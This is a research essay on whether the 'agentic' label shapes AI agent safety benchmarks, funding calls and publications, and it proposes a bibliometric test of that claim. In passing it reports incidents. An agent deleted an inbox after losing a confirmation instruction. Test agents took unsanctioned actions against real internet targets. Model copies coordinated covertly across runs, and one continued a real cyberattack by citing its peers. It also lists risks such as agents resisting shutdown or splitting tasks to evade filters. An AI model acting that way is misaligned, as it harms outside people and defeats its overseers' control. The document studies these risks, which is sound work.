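Researchers could test this without endangering outsiders by giving an agent an aggressive task in a closed environment, adding more and more signs that the targets are real, and recording when it stops or asks for help. None of the 40 benchmarks seems to be built for this, judging by the survey's descriptions. But Li and colleagues finished their search in March 2026, before the incidents came to light, so newer benchmarks may exist.

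They had already identified two related gaps. No benchmark tests how one agent's failure cascades through a group of agents, and nobody has checked benchmark scores against records of real incidents. They describe a third gap that involves no attacker. Agents summarize their own history when it grows too long, and none of the 40 benchmarks tests for cases where the summary leaves out a safety instruction such as "confirm before acting". In February 2026 a user reported that an agent with that instruction had started deleting the contents of an inbox.

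The vocabulary did not create these gaps. Building a realistic test is expensive, and it is also risky, as the incidents themselves showed.

### Proposed reporting standards

Li and colleagues want the creators of each new benchmark to report at least eight things:

- who or what threatens safety, and how much authority the agent has
- how realistic the environment is
- a measure that combines safety with usefulness
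- how often the agent refuses harmless requests
- scores that give more weight to more serious harm
- how much results vary between runs, with confidence intervals
- how they checked any language model that acts as judge
- how closely the scores follow the models' general ability

Most of these would have helped with the problems described above. For example, Wang and colleagues showed that a program that always answers "unsafe" would get a main score of 0.69 out of 1 on R-Judge, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. Reporting mistakes on harmless cases separately would make this flaw obvious.

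Other proposals concern scoring. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ask researchers to publish the full scoring set-up, including the judge's exact version and instructions, and to keep rechecking the judge as models change. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks and finds that the same name often stands for different measurements. In one benchmark a "safety score" records whether a model withholds forbidden information, and in another it is a weighted measure of medical safety. Solanke proposes that each benchmark come with a standard register defining each of its measures.

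A pass rate leaves out how often a danger comes up, as well as how severe it is. Yu and colleagues report that the older model Claude 3 Haiku refused about 85% of harmful sexual requests and 95% of hateful ones. In a large collection of real conversations, the sexual requests were about 42 times as common as the hateful ones. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests are gives roughly 130 times as many failures for the sexual requests, although the two refusal rates look similar.

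Like a rule based on a list of powers, these standards would work without anyone having to agree on what counts as an agent.

### Why varied tests are worth keeping

Li and colleagues also recommend that researchers agree on a common set of eight to ten benchmarks covering all the risks, instead of adding more. A common set would make comparisons much easier. It might also be better maintained than existing benchmarks. Solanke classifies the public code of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale.

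But too much standardization has drawbacks. Developers would have a strong incentive to train their models for the chosen tests, and a flaw like the one in R-Judge's score would mislead everyone at once. A fixed set would also be slow to include new dangers. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of safety benchmarks test only for known risks, and hardly anyone who chose these tests expected the incidents of 2026.

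A small common set could instead provide a basis for comparison while other researchers keep trying new methods. Researchers should avoid averaging all the results into one number. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends separately reporting a model's abilities, its behaviour under attack and its developer's openness. The same reasoning applies to agents, since an average of Grok 4.20's scores would hide both its strong result on AgentDojo and its poor one on AgentHarm.

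### The three conditions applied to benchmarks

Most of the 40 benchmarks are new in content as well as in name. They test actions that a text-only chatbot cannot take, such as sending emails and running code. The two tests of document retrieval are among the exceptions. AgentHarm's similarity to a chatbot test also suggests that some agent benchmarks measure a familiar property in a new setting. Such benchmarks can still be useful, because a model that refuses to describe a fraud might help commit one when it has tools.

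There is little evidence that the name influenced people. Benchmark creators seem to have chosen different methods because they were studying different threats, which would have required different methods under any name. The name is most likely to influence people who use the results, such as a manager who sees a good score for "agent safety" and looks no further. Wang and colleagues worry about this kind of substitution, but they studied models, and nobody has studied how buyers or officials interpret the scores.

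Safety benchmarks for agents are fragmented, but they do not appear to be more so than they would have been without the word "agent". Chatbot benchmarks are inconsistent even on single concepts, and Solanke dates the peak in new safety benchmarks to 2023, before most of the agent benchmarks existed. The label could still have increased the fragmentation somewhat by encouraging researchers to build new benchmarks instead of extending old ones. Researchers could check this by choosing one risk, finding earlier tests of it under other names, and counting how many of the agent benchmark papers on that risk cite or reuse them.

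## Funding for agent safety research: does the label steer the money?

In July 2024, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) closed a call for benchmarks of agents built on language models after granting $25 million. Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do at work.

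Open Philanthropy's call covered dangerous capabilities as well as office work. The funder wanted to know when agents might be able to steal billions of dollars, help spread bioweapons or greatly speed up AI research. It excluded tests of agents' values and alignment, and of whether they refuse harmful requests or resist hidden instructions, because it wanted to measure how competently agents work when they don't refuse. These exclusions would probably have ruled out both AgentHarm and AgentDojo, so describing a project as agent research wasn't enough to qualify it for this money.

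At about the same time, Coefficient Giving invited a wider range of studies on how language models might affect the world. That call closed in May 2024 after only $2 million in grants, compared with $25 million for the benchmark call. The gap isn't a clean measure of the label's pull, because the two calls asked for different work. Benchmarks are expensive to build and run, and Coefficient Giving expected to pay between $0.3 million and $3 million for each. The wider call's grants included a panel of experts making forecasts, which needs much less computing.

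### Who has offered money, and for what

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas. The summaries of four areas mention "LLM agents", which the main text does not define. One of the four is for work on finding inputs that make agents misbehave competently despite their developers' efforts, so this call covered some of the attacks that the benchmark call had left out. Open Philanthropy marked two of these four areas and six of the other 17 as favourites, but these numbers are too small to show a preference for agents. In the same months, its *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant for harder benchmarks and better evaluation methods. The title no longer included the word "agent", but Open Philanthropy was still funding similar work.

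Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the government, has not always used the word "agent" when offering money. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it defined agents as systems that can make longer-term plans, operate semi-autonomously and use tools such as web browsers. An early bounty, also under that name, asked for tests of risks from "autonomous systems". When the UK government launched the institute's Challenge Fund in March 2025, it spoke of protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping control of highly capable systems. The fund had £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, and the institute offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project.

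The institute's larger Alignment Project funds agent safety research without calling it that. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to prevent "AI systems" from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. The project opened with £15 million, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports that the first round funded 60 projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 each. The £27 million total comes from a grants news site, not from the institute.

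The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, has a programme centred on agents. Its *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes £49.8 million of research to help agents deal securely with other agents they have no reason to trust. The dangers include leaked data and agents that persuade or trick each other into giving up their users' goals. ARIA defines agents as "a combination of a set of components with some orchestration logic", and components as "specific tools usable by agents". The definitions are circular, and together they would cover almost any program made of several parts.

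The first Scaling Trust call accounts for only part of the £49.8 million. Multiplying the expected number of projects by their expected sizes gives between £7 million and £25 million. ARIA also plans to fund a public competition between agents, with an initial prize pool of £8 million, and efforts to get companies to adopt the tools.

The American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for its Science of Trustworthy AI programme by May 2026, with grants of up to $5 million. Its overview of the call gives no total budget. Tel Aviv University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP* lists three aims, the third of which covers both the oversight of superhuman AI and "multi-agent risks".

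In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint call by several of these funders, worth up to $10 million. Google DeepMind's partners are Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity concerned with how AI systems cooperate, with support from Google.org. The money could cover ten of the largest projects or about 33 projects at $300,000 each. The research agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, does not explicitly define an agent, but it lists specific risks, including collusion, failures that cascade through a network, covert communication, and groups of agents that resist shutdown or split up a harmful task so that no single agent's safety filter catches it.

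| Call | Date | Money | Subject | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent benchmarks | Closed July 2024 | $25m granted | "LLM agents", with a definition | Large-scale theft or destruction, very rapid AI research |
| AI safety research | Closed April 2025 | About $40m planned | AI in general; "LLM agents" without a definition | Misaligned goals, deception, collusion against oversight |
| Challenge Fund | Launched March 2025 | £5m | AI security in general | Misuse, attacks on critical industries, loss of control |
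| Alignment Project | First awards by March 2026 | £27m awarded | "AI systems" that take harmful actions | Threats to collective security |
| Scaling Trust | First call February 2026 | £49.8m for the whole programme | "Agents", with a circular definition | Data leaks, manipulation by hostile agents |
| Science of Trustworthy AI | Due May 2026 | Up to $5m per grant, no total in the overview | "Frontier AI systems" | Misalignment, multi-agent risks |
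| Joint multi-agent call | Announced June 2026 | Up to $10m | "AI agents", without a definition | Collusion, cascading failures, emergent capabilities |

Adding these sums together would be misleading because some are plans, others are awards, and the funders overlap. For example, the AI Security Institute names both ARIA and Schmidt Sciences among the backers of the Alignment Project. Some funding is also missing from the table. An earlier list of grants from the AI Security Institute includes an Oxford project on agents that run a computer's operating system, but the list has no column for amounts. The US standards agency NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, but it is work on technical standards rather than a research fund.

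The agent calls are small compared with the field's total budget. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed slightly more in August 2026 than in all of 2025. The joint call's $10 million is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

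### Renamed, redirected and displaced work

The "agentic" label misdirects money only if researchers change what they do because of it, or if useful work without the label loses funding. If researchers only rename their projects, funders still support the research they would have supported anyway. People who say that "agentic" research is old work under a new name therefore can't also say, about the same projects, that the name has changed what gets studied.

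Suppose a researcher studies how computer programs bid in simple auctions. If she starts calling the programs "agents" but does the same research, her work is renamed. If she switches to testing language models that bargain over real goods, it is redirected. If she keeps her subject and title and loses the grant to a weaker project with "agentic" in its title, her work is displaced.

Renaming can also cause displacement. If a fund has a fixed budget and a renamed project would not have won under its old name, its grant takes money from another applicant.

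Suppose a fund has 100 units of money to spend, and without the label each unit would buy research worth one point. With the label, 50 units go to renamed projects that would have won funding anyway. Another 30 go to redirected projects, whose researchers spend a tenth of the money learning new methods and then produce work worth 1.2 points per unit. The last 20 go to projects that displace better ones and produce 0.7 points per unit.

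| Use of the money | Units | Points without the label | Points with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed work | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Redirected work | 30 | 30 | 32.4 |
| Work that displaces better projects | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 96.4 |

The label lowers the fund's total by 3.6 points. But if the redirected work is worth 1.5 points per unit rather than 1.2, it adds 40.5 points, the total rises to 104.5, and the label has helped. The result depends mostly on whether work on agents is more valuable than what the researchers did before. Grant titles don't show whether it is, since all 100 units would appear under "agents" in either case.

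Renamed work can also mislead other funders. A funder that adds up the titles might conclude that agent safety already has 100 units and spend its money elsewhere, even though half of that work changed only in name.

Similarly, an official who relied on the titles of real calls could easily think that every agent call funds defences against prompt injection, one of the best-documented ways to make an agent misbehave. The benchmark call and the joint call both centre on agents, but both exclude such defences. Schmidt Sciences says that some excluded topics are already being pursued elsewhere, and Open Philanthropy's $40 million call did cover related attacks.

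### The price of changing subject

The best evidence on how scientists respond to targeted money comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes reserves money for research on topics it chooses. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) compared these topics with scientists' existing work and estimated how much money it takes to attract a scientist whose work is further from the topic.

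Myers found that it takes a substantial increase in expected funding to get a scientist to change research topic even slightly. Expected funding is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a $1 million grant with a one-in-ten chance is worth $100,000 to an applicant, before the cost of writing the proposal. Myers also found that scientists who pursued targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may more than cover the extra cost.

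If AI researchers are similar, calls for work on agents will mostly attract people who already do something close to it, and fewer researchers will change direction than the titles suggest. Renaming a project takes far less effort than learning a new field, so it should be the more common response. However, Myers did not assign calls to scientists at random, and biomedical researchers may be unusually slow to switch because they depend on particular animals, equipment and skills, whereas a computer scientist can connect a model to some tools in an afternoon. The study also measured the distance between topics rather than the effect of a word, so it is better evidence about redirected work than about renamed work.

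### Promotional words and successful proposals

Grant applicants choose words to impress. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) examined more than 900,000 abstracts of successful NIH applications from 1985 to 2020. They identified 139 adjectives that applicants used promotionally, such as "novel" and "innovative", and found that 130 had become more common. The study can't show that these words help win funding, because it covered only successful applications, and unsuccessful applicants may also have started using them more.

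In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (2024), Peng, Qiu and colleagues analysed the full text of tens of thousands of funded and unfunded applications to the NIH, the US National Science Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish charity. A higher percentage of promotional words was associated with up to double the probability of funding.

That large difference is a correlation. Peng and colleagues also found that proposals with more promotional language were more innovative, and that the resulting papers tended to be more productive and more cited. Better ideas may lead applicants to use more promotional language. The researchers also ran a computer-assisted experiment that changed the promotional words in the texts, and they argue that the results show such words help readers grasp an idea's merit. The experiment did not test whether the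 words change funders' decisions about real grants.

An applicant can call almost any project "novel", but calling it "agentic" is a claim about its subject that a reviewer who knows the field can check. I expect the word to help applicants most in a first screening by non-specialists and least with a panel of people who build agents.

A funder could test this directly and fairly cheaply by randomly giving reviewers the same proposals with or without the word "agentic". If reviewers recommended 20% of the plain versions and 30% of the "agentic" ones, the funder would need about 300 independent reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nobody seems to have run this test for agents.

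### Perhaps the money is moving too slowly

Even if fashion is pulling money towards agents, agents may deserve more of it. On 28 July 2026, the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. It had run the same challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, and the institute counted 19 such actions. The 8% rate in one hacking exercise is weak evidence of how often a customer-service agent would misbehave, but these incidents make it hard to dismiss the research as a response to a fashionable word.

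Some incidents also involved several agents acting together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 that used public code repositories to coordinate with other agents across test runs. In another case, an agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue a real cyberattack. The foundation helps fund research on this problem, so it has an interest in drawing attention to such incidents. But the funders announced their joint call in June, before these incidents became public, and their agenda already included coordination and covert channels between agents.

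Grants are slow compared with the technology. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* set a deadline of 8 August 2026, promised decisions in the autumn and allows projects of one or two years, so many results will not arrive until late 2027 or 2028. At the pace METR has measured, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year project. Results about particular models would be badly out of date by then, though a good testing environment might still be useful. ARIA has adapted better than most, with projects as short as three months and, according to its *Funded projects*, new grants every quarter.

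To show that any of these allocations is too large or too small, a critic would need to know how much harm an extra £1 million would prevent in each area, which depends on more than the size of the risk. Suppose hidden instructions will cause £100 million of damage a year and collusion between agents £500 million. Spending £1 million on research might reduce the damage from hidden instructions by 2%, saving £2 million a year, but reduce the damage from collusion by only 0.2%, saving £1 million a year, because collusion is so poorly understood. Research on hidden instructions would then be the better use of the money despite the smaller risk, unless other funders have already paid for the obvious defences.

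No funder has published estimates like these, and with risks this new they would be mostly guesswork. The joint call does include a rough test of neglect, since reviewers must ask whether commercial interests would solve the problem anyway. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list of areas in its $40 million call was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and might not contain the most important ones. That bias can misdirect funding, and it would exist without the word "agent".

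Weak evidence suggests a different imbalance, toward evaluation. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, which relies on an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, puts Open Philanthropy's recorded technical safety grants in 2024 at $28 million, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarks. That share is about $19 million, less than the agent benchmark call alone had granted by July, so the record was probably incomplete or the grants fell in different years. If the percentage is roughly right, most of Open Philanthropy's technical safety funding that year went to evaluation. Whether that was too much depends on what the unfunded work would have achieved.

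### Did the word move the money?

The first condition is that the name changed more than the content. The joint call's rules are designed to prevent this. Schmidt Sciences excludes work that mainly improves agents' abilities "regardless of framing", and proposals that apply existing identity or reputation systems without addressing how AI agents are different, such as how easily they can be copied. It also excludes simple games and auctions unless the applicant can credibly extend the results to realistic agents. The funders presumably expect some applicants to rename existing work. They also know about the older research, since their agenda cites Wooldridge and Jennings's work from 1995.

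The joint call's awards, which would show what the funders chose to support and not just what their rules asked for, were not due until autumn 2026. ARIA's first Scaling Trust projects include watermarks hidden in robots' movements, data from automated manufacturing and models that learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer. Cryptography and watermarking are much older than the current boom, so some of these teams may be continuing earlier work. To find out, a reader would have to compare the proposals with the teams' previous papers. ARIA had expected to fund three research centres and 4 to 12 smaller teams in its theory track, but it began with two teams. Perhaps few suitable researchers were willing to switch, as Myers's results would suggest, or perhaps the contracts took time.

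There is hardly any direct evidence that people responded to the label. At a webinar for Scaling Trust, an applicant asked whether the call covered finding faults in machinery "using AI" or monitoring buildings and bridges "using agentic AI". ARIA (2026) answered that both were in scope for its research on physical security. Engineers monitored bridges long before anyone called the software agentic, so the applicant may have been trying out the new word. But the word made no visible difference, since the machinery question said only "AI" and got the same answer.

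British officials may be responding to the label "security" rather than "agent". The institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the government presented the Challenge Fund as a way to increase AI adoption and economic growth. As with nanotechnology, a broad term connected research to something ministers wanted.

It would be hardest to show that the label made the allocation of funding worse. Total funding has grown so quickly that much of the money for agents may be new rather than diverted from other work. Displacement could still happen within a single call, where proposals compete for a fixed budget. Evidence of that would be in the rejected proposals, which funders rarely publish. ARIA gives no feedback to the applicants it rejects for Scaling Trust, so even they cannot tell whether a different title would have helped.

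## A bibliometric test of the claim

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, could show how much of the growing use of "agentic" reflects new work rather than new names for existing work. Nobody has run the study proposed here. It would cover research papers and grant proposals, so it could not show whether the word misleads people who buy agents.

### Choosing papers by content

Researchers would choose papers by topic, because a search for "agentic" would miss similar work described in other terms. A paper would qualify if it was about a program that uses tools, makes plans or takes several actions in a row, whatever the program is called. The researchers would search AI papers from January 2019 to September 2026 for phrases such as "web navigation", "API calls" and "task planning", but not for "agent" or "agentic".

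Any such search includes some irrelevant papers and misses some relevant ones, so two readers would check a random sample of the papers it found and another of the AI papers it left out. Suppose the search finds 2,000 papers for one year, and the readers estimate from the samples that 80% of them are relevant and that the search missed 400 relevant papers. The best estimate of the topic's size is then 1,600 + 400 = 2,000 papers.

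Researchers who track nanotechnology published a search of this kind in 2008 and revised it in 2013 and 2019. In *Updating a Search Strategy to Track Emerging Nanotechnologies*, Wang, Porter and colleagues (2019) found about 2.3 million records, but only 1.5 million came from words beginning with "nano". The rest came from other terms, such as "graphene" and "quantum dot", and from specialist journals. Some terms counted only alongside certain other words, such as "self-assembly" with "polymer" or "film". The researchers also removed false hits like NaNO2, the formula for sodium nitrite.

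The nanotechnology search needed revising because search terms go out of date. For the 2019 version, the researchers checked about 135 candidate terms, partly by reading samples of 20 records, and added about 35. They applied the new terms to every year since 1991. They also checked whether each term had become common only recently, because a term that had been common for years would mean the old search had missed papers.

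A study of agents should search with two lists of terms, one that an expert would have written in 2019 and one from 2026. The 2019 list will miss new work, which makes the topic's growth look too small and relabeling look too large. The 2026 list will miss old work whose terms are no longer used, which has the opposite effect. If the two lists give similar growth, changes in vocabulary are probably not a serious problem.

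Suominen, Li and colleagues (2016), in *A bibliometric analysis of the development of next generation active nanotechnologies*, attempted something closer to what a bibliometric test for agents would require. They tried to separate "active" nanotechnology, such as devices that respond to their surroundings, from passive materials such as coatings. They started with 757,868 nanotechnology records and built a list of keywords from earlier studies, an expert interview and repeated testing. They admit that deciding what counts as active is somewhat subjective, as deciding what counts as planning would be.

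They also report that rival searches for nanotechnology had come to find much the same papers, partly because scientists were using more "nano" words. Similarly, authors who adopt "agentic" may also adopt phrases such as "tool calling", and the topic search results would then partly reflect the change in vocabulary they are meant to exclude. To check for this, readers could classify 1,000 AI papers chosen at random from each year, without using any search terms. If 4% were on the topic, they would find about 40 a year, too few for detailed tests but enough to notice if the search had badly misjudged the topic's growth.

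### Splitting growth into topic and label

The next step is to count how many papers on the topic use the label ("agentic", "AI agent" or "LLM agent") in the title or abstract. "Agent" alone would be a poor label to count, because several fields have used the word for decades.

Let T be the number of papers on the topic in a year and s the share of them that use the label. The number of labeled papers is then N = T × s, and its growth between two years splits into two factors:

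N₂ / N₁ = (T₂ / T₁) × (s₂ / s₁)

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 papers on a topic use the label in one year, and 1,200 of 2,000 use it two years later. The number of labeled papers has grown 24-fold because the number of papers on the topic has doubled and the labeled share has risen 12-fold, from 5% to 60%. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add up, the topic's growth accounts for 22% of the increase and wider use of the label for 78%.

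Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, applied the same kind of split to mathematics papers on arXiv, where many scientists post papers before peer review. The number posted per month rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Measured on a logarithmic scale, about 67% of the growth came from more authors, 18% from more papers per author and 15% from smaller teams.

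The 12-fold factor does not yet measure relabeling, because systems within the topic may have become more autonomous, in which case more of them fit the label. Readers would therefore also have to sort the papers by how autonomous their systems are. The invented figures below have the same totals as before.

| Kind of system | Papers in the first year | With the label | Papers two years later | With the label |
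|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 1,000 | 400 (40%) |
| High autonomy | 200 | 30 (15%) | 1,000 | 800 (80%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) |

If 80% of the systems had remained low-autonomy, the later labeling rates would have produced a share of 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48%. So of the 55-point rise, 12 points came from the shift to more autonomous systems, and 43 came from authors using the label more often for similar systems. Applying the first year's labeling rates to the later mix of systems instead attributes about 4 points to the shift and 51 to labeling, so the study should report both results.

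If the labeled share hardly rose at either level of autonomy, the name would not have changed more than the content, and the rival explanation would be right about these papers. The OpenAlex counts of "agentic AI" cannot show whether this happened, because they are measured as a share of all computer science papers instead of papers on the topic.

### Dating the boom

The study also needs a start date for the boom. It would be better to estimate this date from the data than to choose 2023 because ChatGPT had just appeared. Kleinberg's burst detection algorithm does this by assuming that a word has a normal rate of use and a higher rate during a burst. For each year, it calculates how well each rate fits the number of papers using the word. It then picks the sequence of normal and burst years that fits best overall, with a penalty for every switch into a burst so that small fluctuations don't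 count as bursts.

Suppose the normal rate is 5% and the burst rate is 10%. If 60 of a year's 1,000 papers use the word, the normal rate fits better. If 90 use it, the burst rate fits about 500,000 times better, which easily outweighs an ordinary penalty.

In *Measuring scientific buzz*, Vasan and West (2018) applied the algorithm to keywords in AI papers from 1990 to 2016. They combined some spelling variants and kept only keywords that appeared in at least 20 papers, which left 2,770. "Neural networks" had by far the strongest burst, from 1991 to 2000. Neural networks are now the basis of every large language model, so the end of a word's burst is poor evidence that the technology it names failed.

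In the same preliminary study, nearly 80% of new keywords did not last beyond their first year. "Agentic" has lasted longer than most new terms, but that could be because the technology is useful or because the word itself is useful.

The date should apply to the whole field, not to each author separately. Contaldi describes a dispute that shows why. Kusumegi and colleagues reported that scientists who adopt language models for drafting post 24% to 89% more preprints. They dated each scientist's adoption from the first month in which an abstract looked AI-written. A scientist who posts five abstracts in a month has five chances to set off the detector, so the recorded adoption date tends to land in a productive month. Critics showed that the method finds a benefit even with placebo adoption dates. Dating each author's adoption of "agentic" from their first paper with that label would produce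 the same false increase in output.

### What would refute each hypothesis

Each alleged harm needs its own measurement and comparison group. The thresholds in the table are judgements about which effects are too small to matter, and researchers should set them before seeing the results.

| Alleged harm | Measurement | Comparison group | Result that would refute the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
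| Blurred capability claims | Autonomy claimed in the abstract minus autonomy described in the methods | Papers on the same topic from the same year without the label | Labeled papers exaggerate by at most a quarter of a level more than unlabeled ones |
| Fragmented evaluation | Shared citations, shared benchmarks and spread of definitions | Safety papers on text-only chatbots, and agent papers without the label | Agent papers drift apart no faster than chatbot papers, or equally fast with and without the label |
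| Misdirected funding | Success rates of proposals and the later value of projects that narrowly won | Similar proposals to the same call without the label | The label changes the success rate by less than 3 percentage points, or labeled narrow winners turn out just as well |

A small study that finds no difference would not refute the claim, because the entire 95% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, has to lie within the threshold.

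### Claims and actual autonomy

For the first test, one group of readers would see only abstracts, with "agent" and "agentic" replaced by "system". They would use a five-level scale like that of the AI Agent Index to rate how much autonomy each abstract claims. A second group would see only the methods sections, with the same words replaced, and use the same scale to rate how much autonomy the system has. The exaggeration, E, is the first rating minus the second. If an abstract describes a refund program that "resolves complaints independently" (level 4) but, according to the methods section, an employee approves every payment (level 2), E is 2.

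The regression is:

E = α + βL + γX + topic + year + error

L is 1 if the paper uses the label and 0 otherwise. X stands for other features that might affect exaggeration, such as whether the authors work for a company that sells the system. The topic and year terms account for differences shared by all papers on a topic or from a year. The test is meant to estimate β, the average extra exaggeration in labeled papers compared with unlabeled papers that are otherwise alike. If exaggeration typically varies by about one level, 250 papers with the label and 250 without would give an 80% chance of detecting a β of a quarter of a level.

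The term for the year is necessary because exaggeration may be growing across the whole field. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) counted sensational words in abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, while the rate in arXiv papers outside machine learning rose much more slowly.

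People should rate at least a large sample themselves rather than leave all the rating to language models, which could score AI-written abstracts differently for reasons unrelated to autonomy. When Rangarajan and Krishnan asked six models how readable the NeurIPS abstracts were, the models' scores rose after 2022 although all 15 standard readability formulas showed a decline, possibly because models prefer the smooth style that other models produce.

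The label itself may exaggerate, and ratings made with it hidden would miss that effect. To measure it, the study could randomly show some readers the original abstracts and others the altered ones. If readers rated the same abstract 3.4 on average with the word and 3.0 without it, the label alone would be adding 0.4 of a level. This would be direct evidence on whether people respond to the name, which the historical cases mostly lack.

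### Shared citations, benchmarks and definitions

The study would measure fragmentation in three ways among safety papers on the same risk:

- Shared citations. For each pair of papers, divide the number of references they have in common by the number of different references in both lists. Two papers with 40 references each, eight of them shared, score 8 / 72 = 0.11.
- Shared benchmarks. Count how often two randomly chosen papers use at least one benchmark in common.
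- Spread of definitions. Record whether each paper's definition of an agent requires tools, memory, free choice of steps, lasting effects or several models. Two definitions that differ on two of these five points score 0.4.

Chatbot papers would need a different checklist, for what counts as a harmful answer, so only the change over time is comparable. For each measure of overlap, F, the regression is:

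F = subject + year + β(agent × after) + error

"Agent × after" is 1 for papers about agents published after the boom began and 0 for all others. If the average overlap in citations falls from 0.10 to 0.06 for agents and from 0.10 to 0.08 for chatbots, β is −0.02, the extra fall for agents. If the hypothesis is right, β should be negative for citations and benchmarks and positive for the spread of definitions.

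A negative β for citations would not by itself show that the label is responsible, because new technology also gives researchers new work to cite. The second comparison therefore covers only agent research. If the label divides the field, a labeled and an unlabeled paper on the same risk should share fewer references than two unlabeled papers on that risk.

Fast growth can also look like fragmentation. A topic with twice as many papers has more work to cite and more groups building benchmarks. The chatbot papers should therefore come from a subject that grew at a similar rate. A count of the different benchmarks in use should also draw on samples of equal size from each year. Contaldi needed this precaution when measuring how concentrated mathematics publishing had become. The share of papers with an author who appeared on three or more papers that month rose from 7.8% to 23.5% in a year,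 but only to 10.8% in a sample of the original size.

Two papers that use the same benchmark can at least be compared. Li and colleagues' consistency check addresses the separate question of whether different benchmarks agree.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding, an old method with new names

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is a well-documented example of lost connections in language research. Given several answers from a language model, it picks the one that agrees best, on average, with the others. In symbols, it chooses the candidate y′ that maximizes the sum of G(y, y′) over all sampled answers y, where G measures how well two answers agree.

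Suppose a model calculates a refund five times and gets $28, $30, $31, $50 and $50. If G counts only exact matches, the method picks $50, the most frequent answer. If G rewards closeness, it picks $31, which has the smallest total distance from the other answers.

A popular technique called self-consistency samples several answers and returns the most frequent one. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, show that this is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with exact matching. They show the same for range voting and for some methods of combining several models' answers, whose creators also did not mention MBR. Language researchers had used MBR by name since the 1990s. The share of papers that mention it in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language research, later declined even as the idea spread. The peak was around 2009 according to the paper's text, but in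 the mid-2010s according to the graph's caption.

Bertsch and colleagues found that, with the connection to MBR lost, people who extended self-consistency rediscovered other features of MBR, and newer methods often didn't apply what was known from MBR about how to sample answers. The term "self-consistency" also broadened from one specific method to a catch-all, much as "agent" has. But a fresh start can also help. One rediscovered method, from 2018, came from a different branch of statistics and brought new bounds on the error.

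The case suggests also measuring the proportion of papers on agents that cite any work on the same problem from before 2023. If labeled papers do this as often as unlabeled ones from the same year, the new term has not cut them off from earlier work.

MBR could also serve as a trial run. Researchers know that self-consistency and MBR are closely related, so they could check whether their content search and citation measures detect the missing link between the two literatures. If the methods fail on this known case, researchers should not trust them for work on agents.

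### Similar proposals, different words

The funding test requires rejected proposals, which funders seldom publish, because winning proposals alone can't show whether a word helped. If 60 of 100 winning proposals use "agentic", the word looks helpful if 40% of all proposals used it and harmful if 80% did. A funder would have to give researchers confidential access to its archive. Some have done so before, since Peng and colleagues' study of promotional language in grant applications included unfunded ones.

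The researchers would delete the label from every proposal, use a computer to find pairs with similar content within the same call, and have readers confirm the matches. With p as the chance of winning, the regression is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + βL + γX + matched pair

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the predicted chances between 0 and 1. X includes the applicants' experience and the size of the request. If the label multiplies the odds by 1.5, a proposal with a 20% chance without the label would have a 27% chance with it.

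Showing that the label helps proposals win grants would not by itself show that money went to the wrong work, so the study would also have to look at projects that only just won. If the label gave proposals an unearned boost, some of these projects would have lost without it, so labeled narrow winners should achieve less on average than unlabeled ones. Specialists could judge the results two years after the grants end, without seeing the titles. This part of the test is the least reliable, because good safety research may take longer than that to prove useful.

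### Authors choose their labels

The regressions compare papers and proposals that use the label with ones that don't, but authors choose whether to use it. Ambitious authors may be more likely both to write "agentic" and to exaggerate, in which case β would partly measure ambition. Including the authors' institutions and previous papers in X helps, but nobody can measure everything that influences the choice.

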